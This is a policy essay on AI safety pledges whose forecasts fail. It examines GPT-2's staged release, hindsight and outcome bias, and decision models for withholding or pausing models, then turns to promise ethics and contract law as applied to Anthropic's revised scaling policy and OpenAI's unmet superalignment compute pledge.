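The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. None of the misuses OpenAI had listed requires AGI to arrive suddenly. In its six-month review, OpenAI wrote that the problems of large models were "going to grow, rather than diminish, over time", which describes a gradual process. The company's later account fits only one of its motives, the wish to set a precedent for much more powerful systems. But that precedent would be useful whether they arrived suddenly or gradually, so being wrong about the pace of progress would not have made the exercise pointless.

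Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof where "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Two outsiders who spoke to Nolan doubted that gradual release is always safe. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said it works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that it can expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them.

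Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Brundage was defending his own work, and The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's new position suited a company that sells access to its models. Zvi supported iterative deployment under proper precautions but rejected OpenAI's use of GPT-2 as a cautionary tale, writing that "the concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight".

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the passage, while each of four other groups also read that a particular ending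 was the true one.

Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%, although everyone had been told to judge from the passage. False reports had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff's six versions of the experiment allowed 24 such comparisons. The reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

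The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it rather unimportant. Knowing the outcome can similarly affect what a reader notices about GPT-2. A reader who knows that it caused little harm notices the story about four-horned unicorns, while a reader who had lived through a wave of machine-written fraud would notice the convincing fake reviews.

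In Fischhoff's experiments, learning how an event ended roughly doubled the odds people gave that ending, on average. Suppose someone in 2019 saw a 20% chance that GPT-2 would cause serious harm, or odds of four to one against. If learning that nothing happened doubled those odds to eight to one, they would now put the original chance at about 11%. An original estimate of 5% would fall to 2.6%. These examples stretch Fischhoff's result somewhat, because he tested endings that students had thought less than 50% likely, and the effect was weaker for the more likely ones.

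Fischhoff also found that students could not ignore their knowledge of the outcome when he asked them to. Later results are more mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reported average estimates of about 61% with hindsight and 50% without, a gap close to Fischhoff's. But participants who had first judged an event with hindsight lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when the researchers asked them to judge it as if they did not know the outcome, so people can sometimes correct for hindsight.

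In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning the outcome, the reverse of the usual finding. But their memories of what they had expected moved towards what had happened. That shift is a reason to trust what OpenAI and its critics wrote in 2019 over what anyone, including Brundage, recalls in 2025. For example, Howard noted in a post the day after the announcement that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident that a larger model would cause significant harm.

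Hindsight bias also affects later forecasts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes how "a seemingly surprise-free past" can lead to many surprises later, because people underestimate how much they have to learn. Someone who now thinks GPT-2 was obviously harmless may be too confident that they would recognise a harmful model.

### Outcome bias

A person can judge the chances correctly and still fault a decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this by telling people the exact risk. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his doctor decided to operate. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable)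 to 3 (clearly correct). Each student rated it once with the patient surviving and once with the patient dying, and the two versions were placed far apart in the questionnaire.

The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. In the 140 pairs of ratings that differed only in the result, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time, the failed one higher 9% of the time, and the two equally in the rest. The sample was only twenty students, but researchers later repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found larger differences, even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

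Outcome bias can make a company look foolish for delaying a model that turns out to be harmless, and sensible for releasing an untested model that happens to cause no accident. Over time, the industry may learn from such comparisons to take more risks, even if none of those risks was worth taking.

Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes are sometimes relevant. When outsiders do not know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the warning signs were there, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide them. This applies to AI companies, which know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else. Outcomes also help with later decisions of the same kind. The quiet months after each GPT-2 release were a good reason to worry less about publishing the next larger model, but OpenAI did not have that information in February 2019.

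### A decision that is right although the forecast usually fails

The final premise, that caution against a small chance is not worth its cost, depends on more than the chance. On a simple model, a company should withhold an AI system when

p·f·H > c + k

where p is the chance that release would lead to serious harm, f is the share of the harm that withholding would avert, and H is the size of the harm. On the other side, c is the cost of the delay and k is the credibility the company loses if nothing happens.

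Suppose p = 0.05, f = 0.3, H = 100 and c = 1, so that the harm would be a hundred times as bad as the delay. Withholding averts 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 units of harm on average. If a false alarm does not damage the company's credibility (k = 0), the only loss from withholding is the delay, which is 1, so the company should withhold. If k = 1, the delay and the lost credibility add up to 2, which is more than 1.5, so the company should release. The forecast of harm would fail 95% of the time in both cases, so its failure cannot show which decision was right.

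With the other figures unchanged, the lowest chance of harm that justifies withholding rises with k:

| Cost of a false alarm (k) | Withhold if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 26 | 90% |

The bottom row is close to the burden of proof Brundage complained about. In that row, a company that waited until it was 90% sure of serious harm would be acting sensibly only if a false alarm did 26 times as much damage as the delay.

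Hindsight can also easily reverse the answer. If the chance of harm was 5% but a critic now remembers it as 2.6%, withholding looks wrong even with k = 0.

Nobody can estimate p for a new kind of model to within a few percentage points. OpenAI published no figure for any of these quantities in 2019, and a range of 2% to 10% for p would have supported either choice. To show that the decision was bad, a critic has to argue that no reasonable estimate at the time could justify it. For GPT-2, the most promising argument is that f was low. Howard had worked out that a copy would cost a determined government very little, so withholding the model could avert only a small part of the harm he feared most. But the delay also did little harm, because researchers could use the smaller versions in the meantime.

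### How much credibility a false alarm costs

The size of k depends on how people react to false alarms. Most of the evidence concerns tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties in areas where different shares of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths from a tornado of the same kind. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

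Other researchers found little or no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and most thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they acted on a warning. The survey relied on self-reports, and people may overstate how often they respond to warnings. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that their statistics did not capture.

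*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that avoids both problems, though its stakes are lower. Participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and decided better when they also saw the probability of frost. The harm a false alarm does therefore depends partly on whether the warning was presented as certain.

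AI warnings probably have a higher k than tornado warnings because they are rare, which makes a single failure stand out, and because they often come from companies that profit from the attention. Marcus was still using the GPT-2 episode against Anthropic in 2026. Yet Apple, Google and Microsoft all joined Anthropic's project to repair flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, so the earlier false alarm did not stop important listeners from acting. These companies may have responded to Anthropic's test results rather than its reputation. The anecdotes show that people remember a false alarm, but they don't measure how much less people heed the next warning.

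A small loss of trust can still matter if a much more important warning comes later. Suppose a future warning would be worth 10 units if everyone heeded it, and one false alarm now leads a tenth of the audience to ignore it. Then k = 1, which is enough to make withholding wrong in the example. This is the serious version of Karnofsky's worry that others would dismiss Anthropic as alarmist if it paused alone. But the formula leaves out the credibility a developer loses if it gives no warning before a disaster, which would make it harder to persuade anyone that its next model is safe.

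### When caution prevents the harm it predicted

A forecast can turn out wrong because people believed it and acted on it. If a village council expects a water shortage and bans garden watering, and the taps keep running, residents may conclude that the reservoir was never in danger, even though the ban may have prevented the shortage. An AI safety pledge may likewise prevent the harm that was forecast, and critics who cite the absence of harm as evidence against the pledge have to rule this out.

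Defenders can also use this explanation too freely. If developers withheld a model 1,000 times, each time with a 5% chance of harm without that caution, and the caution prevented 30% of the harms, the model would have been harmless anyway in 950 cases. Harm would occur despite the caution in 35 cases, and the caution would prevent it in 15. Nothing bad would happen in 965 cases, but the caution would be the reason in only 15 of them, or 1.6%. If the chance of harm were 50% and the caution 90% effective, it would be the reason in 47% of the cases without harm. Showing that a precaution worked therefore requires separate evidence that the danger was serious and that the measure could stop it.

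The best evidence about GPT-2 comes from its copies. From August 2019 anyone could download OpenGPT-2, which was about as good as the model OpenAI was still withholding. If withholding had been preventing serious misuse, misuse should have risen soon afterwards, or at the latest after OpenAI published its own model in November. OpenAI's monitors saw no rise by November, and Clark later judged that most of the damage came with much better systems. This suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

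OpenAI's caution may still have had indirect effects. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 also chose staged release. To show that these groups prevented harm, one would have to find people who wanted to misuse the model but gave up because they could not get it.

The question is still open for Claude Mythos Preview. One test would compare attacks on software that Anthropic's partners repaired early with attacks on similar software whose owners had no access to the model. Another would use Anthropic's records of the requests that Fable 5 blocks, if outside experts could check how many came from real attackers and would have worked. The strongest evidence would come if a rival published an equally capable model without safeguards. A sharp rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws would then suggest that the restriction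 had been limiting them.

The pause letter did not lead to a pause, so it cannot have prevented harm that way. Its supporters could claim that the publicity made companies more careful. To show this, they would need evidence from inside the companies, such as records of a release that managers delayed because of the letter.

### The value of waiting

If a step cannot be undone, that is a further reason for caution, even when harm is unlikely. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. An owner who waits can learn more before deciding, but loses that option once the area is developed. Arrow and Fisher therefore argued that the expected benefits of an irreversible step should count for less, even for someone who does not mind taking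 risks.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 1 in its first six months and 6 after that. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing the weights would cause harm of 100. After six months of study the developer will know whether it is dangerous, and nobody else will publish a similar model. If the developer instead keeps the weights private, offers the model over the internet, and cuts off access as soon as the danger is clear, the harm is only 10.

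| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never release the model | – | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | 1 + 6 − 0.05 × 100 | 2 |
| Study the model for six months, then publish if safe | 0.95 × 6 | 5.7 |
| Offer online access now, continue if safe | 1 + 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 | 6.2 |

Publishing now is better than never releasing the model, so a developer who considered only these two options would publish. Waiting is much better than either. If the developer can take the model back, releasing it at once is best.

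OpenAI's 2025 comparison is weak because learning from release is a good policy for a service such as ChatGPT, which the company can change or switch off, whereas the critics of 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2's weights. Zvi made a similar distinction between open and closed deployment, but he went too far in saying that the staged release had kept the ability to turn the model off. OpenAI could refuse to publish the next size, but it could not withdraw one it had already published. In its 2025 text, OpenAI treated weights more cautiously than other releases and said that developers who share them should consider how a malicious user might modify the model.

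Waiting has less advantage when others are close behind. If a dangerous model would do 70% of the harm anyway because a rival publishes one like it, waiting is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 70 = 2.2, barely more than the 2 from publishing now. Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something. A developer who learns nothing in six months faces the same choice again but has lost the early benefits, which reduces the value of publishing from 2 to 1. OpenAI did learn some things from the staged release of GPT-2, such as how credible readers found its stories.

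The argument is weaker when the pledge is to pause training. A company that stops for a long time may lose its staff, its customers and its place at the frontier, and may not get them back. The pause is then partly irreversible too, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning counts against pausing as well as against continuing.

### The record of AI forecasters

Past forecasts give some idea of whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate the danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the first 38 questions to have known answers, out of 172 in total.

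Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures of AI ability, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The largest surprise was in mathematics, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured. The experts forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply extending the existing trend.

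A survey that asked 421 people interested in AI to predict how things would stand at the end of 2025 gave a more mixed picture. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so they were hardly inclined to dismiss the technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results:

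| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real programming problems solved (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking exercises solved (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

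The forecasters predicted AI performance fairly well on most tests of ability but badly underestimated hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview a few months later. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. That rating is a company's judgement about what a model could do rather than a count of actual attacks.

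Forecasts for the end of 2026 may also prove too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, close to the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

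These errors run in the opposite direction to OpenAI's mistake about GPT-2. The tournament and the surveys mostly asked what AI would be able to do, whereas OpenAI misjudged what people would do with it and how soon. Underestimating future abilities makes a pledge look less urgent than it is, while overestimating how quickly people will misuse them makes it look more urgent. Someone estimating p needs to estimate both, and knowing that forecasters usually underestimate abilities is not enough to correct an estimate of misuse.

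The tournament also does not settle which side is right about the gravest dangers. Participants who had done better on the short-term questions were about as worried about a catastrophe by 2100 as those who had done worse. So a critic who was right about GPT-2 and a pessimist who correctly predicted the pace of progress have both shown little about the risks of a far stronger model.

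## Whether a failed forecast releases the one who made the pledge

A pledge can be a sensible decision and still rest on a forecast that later fails. Its maker then has to decide whether to go on keeping it. The argument for stopping runs as follows:

1. I made the promise for a reason.
2. You knew the reason.
3. The reason has failed.
4. So I no longer have to keep the promise.

A failed forecast sometimes clearly does release the person who made the pledge. If a neighbour promises to water your tomatoes because she expects a heatwave, and it rains all week, you won't complain that she stayed indoors. But the rain watered the tomatoes anyway, and you would have released her at once if she had asked. Safety pledges are rarely this simple, and each step of the argument for release is open to objection.

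### Objections to the argument for release

People promise an action, not the result they hope it will bring. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick examined what ordinary moral opinion implies about promises. He thought that people ordinarily remain bound by a promise even if they come to doubt that the promised action will achieve its purpose. On this view, a company that promised to pause cannot excuse itself merely by deciding that pauses make nobody safer.

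People can know why someone made a promise without agreeing that the promise depends on that reason. Sidgwick thought that if both sides shared a mistaken belief, most people would probably still consider the promise binding unless the two had expressly made it conditional, though he admitted that common opinion was unsure. Thousands of people hear a public pledge, and they may have different ideas about why the company made it.

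Whether the forecast behind a pledge has failed is often a matter of degree, and the judgment is usually made by whoever made the pledge, who may gain from dropping it. For example, Anthropic could call governments' slow response a failed forecast when a more patient observer could call it a delay.

The conclusion also leaves out what other people have done in the meantime. Sidgwick imagined saying that he would give up alcohol for a year and then drinking after a week. People would laugh at him as inconsistent if he had only stated an intention, but they would blame him as untrustworthy if he had pledged it, because he would have deliberately raised an expectation in others.

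The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon based his theory of promising on the expectations that promises create. In his view, if you deliberately assure someone who wants the assurance that you will do something, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. People who carelessly lead others to expect something have a weaker duty, he argued, to take reasonable steps to prevent the resulting loss, for instance by giving a timely warning or compensation. A failed forecast might therefore end the duty to do what one promised but leave a duty to the people who relied on the promise.

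One could avoid these difficulties by treating every promise as void once circumstances have changed materially. Sidgwick objected that this rule makes the duty to keep promises much less definite. He found common sense "clearly divided" on promises of this kind.

### The coronation flat and the Danube dams

Judges have to decide whether a failed forecast releases a party from a contract, and the classic English case is the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903). On 20 June 1902 Henry agreed to hire Krell's flat in Pall Mall for 26 and 27 June, when the coronation processions of Edward VII were due to pass. The price was £75, of which he paid £25 in advance. The written contract did not mention the processions. The king fell ill, the processions did not take place on those days, and Henry refused to pay the remaining £50.

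The trial judge in *Krell v. Henry* found that the contract contained an unwritten condition that the procession would take place, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams reasoned that both sides had regarded the procession as the foundation of the contract, and that neither could reasonably have expected its postponement. He distinguished this from hiring a cab to the Derby. If the race is cancelled, the passenger must still pay, because any cab would have done and the race was only the passenger's motive.

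The same judges were stricter with a man named Hutton, who had hired a steamboat to watch the king's naval review and cruise round the fleet. The review was cancelled, but Hutton still had to pay because the fleet was still there and he could have had part of what he wanted.

Treaties raise the same question. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change and the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform what the state still has to do, and the state must not have caused it by its own breach.

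Hungary tried this plea in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in 1992, citing political upheaval, lower expected profits and new knowledge about the environment. The court refused to release Hungary from the treaty. It found that politics and profitability had not been an essential basis of the agreement, and that the parties had foreseen that environmental knowledge might develop, since the treaty contained clauses for adjusting to it. On a separate plea of emergency, the court held that Hungary had helped cause the situation it complained of.

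These cases and the philosophers' arguments suggest four tests.

| Test | Coronation flat | Danube dams |
|---|---|---|
| Did both sides share the premise? | Yes, as the basis of the deal | Not as an essential basis |
| Could they have foreseen its failure? | Not reasonably | Yes, and the treaty allowed for it |
| Did the promisor help cause it? | No | In part, on the plea of emergency |
| Had others relied on the promise? | Krell had kept the flat free for two days | Czechoslovakia had built much of its share |
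| Result | Henry released | Hungary still bound |

No court has applied these tests to a voluntary AI safety policy. Krell and Henry had signed a contract, and Hungary had signed a treaty, but Anthropic made a public statement and asked for nothing definite in return. The cases can help answer the moral question, but they do not show that anyone could have sued.

### The quarrel over Anthropic's promise

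The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 revision is largely about what the company had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking because he suspected Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. Some employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company's models from state-backed hackers.

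These are one man's recollections of private conversations, but some public evidence supports them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accusing him of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought the quotation was a poor example, but he conceded that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this "merits criticism".

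Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He did not think the company should pause merely because it had once said it would, and he gave it credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people who break promises should answer for it.

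Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, including in response to what other developers did. He had seen it as a first version that would need large changes. He wanted outsiders to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that any loosening was dishonourable, a presumption he thought would make companies afraid to admit mistakes. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably.

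Karnofsky is right that a company should be able to correct a bad safety rule. But if outsiders judged a change only on its merits, the company's promise would make no difference. A promise is supposed to give its maker a further reason to act that still counts when the original plan looks less attractive. Karnofsky did want some friction when Anthropic revised its policy, though less than there had been. A policy revised on those terms is closer to a statement of intent than to a pledge, and Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic in future write "intending" where it used to write "committed".

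### The four tests applied to Anthropic

Anthropic and its readers only partly shared the premise that others would follow. The company had said it hoped to influence rivals and governments, but in the 2023 text it did not make the pause depend on their cooperation, except in an extreme emergency. Readers could reasonably have thought that Anthropic would pause first and hope others followed.

Sidgwick discussed a similar problem with promises to a whole community, such as oaths of office, which some people understand strictly and others loosely. He proposed asking what an average person would expect in the circumstances. Someone who departs from that common understanding without saying so should bear any resulting loss. Officials have the excuse that they must use a fixed form of words, but Anthropic chose its own wording and could have corrected the strict reading at any time.

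The failure was also foreseeable. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that commercial pressure would weaken the commitments, and Anthropic itself had made provisions in case rivals pressed ahead.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic contributed to the failure, but it was probably not the main cause. Mowshowitz complained that over several years its leaders had rarely described the danger with proper urgency or called loudly enough for the government action whose absence they later regretted. He also judged that its models were clearly at the frontier by 2026, which made Anthropic one of the competitors that other companies were afraid to fall behind. But its policy had helped inspire laws in California and New York, and no single company could have determined American policy.

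The evidence that people relied on the pledges is strongest for recruitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, claimed that Anthropic had used the commitments to attract staff who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to try such rules out in companies so that lawmakers could adopt them. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who had promised what to whom, and who had made plans based on those promises.

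These tests mostly count against releasing Anthropic on the ground that its forecast failed. Its better argument is that pausing alone would have harmed the public it had promised to protect, by leaving the lead to less careful companies. Sidgwick considered the case of someone who comes to believe, before keeping a promise, that keeping it will harm the person they made it to. Nobody should hand over poison because they promised to, even if the other person insists that it is wholesome. But he could not say at what point, in less extreme cases, the person who made the promise should defer to the other's judgement.

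Anthropic's case is much less clear-cut than the poison example. Informed people disagreed about whether pausing alone would do harm, and Karnofsky thought it might be right in some future circumstances. To accept the argument, the public therefore has to trust the company's judgement, but the pledge had been valuable partly because it reduced the need for that trust.

### Which way the escape clause cuts

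The broader escape clause in the October 2024 footnote gives Anthropic some protection, since anyone who had read it could not fairly claim to have expected an unconditional pause. But people who had made decisions based on the 2023 text had seen only the exception for an extreme emergency.

In another respect the clause makes Anthropic's position worse, because it shows that the company had foreseen uncooperative rivals. Their behaviour cannot have surprised it as the king's illness surprised Henry. Anthropic was more like Hungary, whose treaty already had a procedure for new knowledge. When people foresee a problem and agree on a rule for it, they have less reason to claim that an unwritten exception also releases them.

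To invoke that rule, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic had to press for regulation and acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models. In February 2026 it used its general power to amend the policy instead of invoking the rule, and conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The board did have the power to remove the commitment. But if Anthropic could do so whenever it liked, the careful conditions in the escape clause had little purpose, because the company could delete the promise without meeting them. A reader of the clause could reasonably assume that it was the only way out of the commitment.

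Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the escape clause, and did not think that would have been obviously wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans. He also feared that a last-minute exit would teach other companies to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. These are good reasons for announcing the change early, but they do not show that the clause allowed it.

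Anthropic therefore stayed within the letter of its policy, because it had reserved the power to change it and did so before any model had triggered a pause. It still disappointed expectations that its own staff had encouraged, and its failed forecasts do not fully excuse that. It owed something close to Scanlon's weaker duty to prevent loss, and its record on that duty is mixed. It explained the change openly and offered regular risk reports in place of the old commitment. But according to Thomas, many employees could read drafts close to the final version for at least three months beforehand, and some had known of the idea since January 2025. The public learned of the new policy on the day it took effect. A few months' notice would have allowed job applicants and lawmakers to respond before the decision was final.

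### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

A pledge can also lapse when its forecast has not failed. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would look for ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and hoped to solve the main technical problems in that time. Its stated reason was that superintelligence might arrive before 2030 and nobody knew how to control it.

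Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Its quarterly budgets fell far short, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious projects. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

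Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence after Altman returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

OpenAI had also never explained how to calculate the 20%. One source described several possible readings, which differ greatly. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

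| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

On the first reading, OpenAI was clearly breaking its promise by May 2024, but on the last, a team with 1% of the compute would still have been on schedule. Kahn's report shows that the researchers did not get what most readers would have expected. Because OpenAI never defined its target, however, the report cannot show that the company missed it.

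In a 2024 letter, U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% compute commitment. According to NDTV, the company answered that it would, and Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and expected "many teams to contribute". But that problem was controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models as separate and additional. Counting that work towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

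None of this depended on a failed forecast. Superintelligence before 2030 looked at least as likely in May 2024 as it had ten months earlier, and rapid progress since then has strengthened the reason for the pledge. OpenAI did not claim otherwise. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing the models then under development over theoretical work for future ones. At most, they had changed their minds about the means, and Sidgwick thought that such a change does not ordinarily release anyone from a promise.

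OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit researchers for the team, and told them how much compute the work would receive. Anyone who left another job because of that promise had a stronger claim than a member of the public who had only read about the plan. The four years run until July 2027, so on a generous reading OpenAI could still provide the promised compute, but the team it recruited in 2023 will not be there to use it.

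## How to word a pledge whose forecast may fail

Part of the trouble over OpenAI's compute promise and Anthropic's pause commitment came from their wording. OpenAI never defined its 20%, and Anthropic put its broadest exception in a footnote. Clearer drafting would have helped in both cases, but even a clearly worded pledge, if it is strict, will sometimes require the wrong action because its forecast was wrong. Loosening the pledge to avoid this leaves little protection against the temptations that made it necessary.

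### Binding oneself and staying free to adapt

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued for strictness in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for dams there, but everyone can predict that once people have built houses, protecting them will be the sensible choice. So people build, and the government pays for dams that a ban on building would have made unnecessary.

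An AI company faces a similar problem. It may sincerely intend to stop when its safeguards fall behind, but by then its customers will be waiting and its rivals will be close. Rivals who expect it to keep going have little reason to hold back themselves.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies people who expect to be tempted to overspend but also expect to learn more about what they need. They want to limit their future choices but keep enough freedom to act on what they learn. The best solution always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions that minimum is the only limit they need.

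Suppose a company must later decide how many weeks of safety work to do before it releases a model. Its best forecast today is ten weeks, but the right number will vary around that with variance σ². When it decides, the company will know the right number, but commercial pressure will make it stop b weeks early. The loss is the square of the error, so one large error counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same number of weeks.

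- Expected loss if the company stays free: b²
- Expected loss under a fixed ten-week rule: σ²

With b = 2 and σ = 3, the company loses 4 if it stays free and 9 if it follows the rule. It should stay free, even though it knows it will always stop two weeks too soon. If its forecasts were better and σ were 1, the rule would be the better choice, with a loss of only 1.

A trigger can improve on both. Suppose the company promises to set the number of weeks by a test result that explains 80% of the variance. The unexplained 20% leaves a loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. With these figures, a trigger is better than leaving the company free to choose if it explains more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the variance.

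This assumes that the company measures honestly. If it can shorten the work by m weeks by choosing easier tests, the loss rises to 1.8 + m². At about a week and a half, the trigger is no better than leaving the company free to decide. At two weeks it is worse, because the company shortens the work by as much as it is tempted to and also relies on an imperfect test.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
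|---|---|
| Fixed rule of ten weeks | 9 |
| Trigger, with tests that shorten the work by two weeks | 5.8 |
| Free choice | 4 |
| Free choice, but never less than seven weeks | 3.5 |
| Trigger, with tests that shorten the work by one week | 2.8 |
| Trigger, measured honestly | 1.8 |

The figure for the seven-week minimum assumes that the right number follows a bell curve. A minimum is only a small improvement over free choice, but outsiders can easily check it and it doesn't depend on any test. Anthropic kept something like a minimum in 2026 by retaining its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did.

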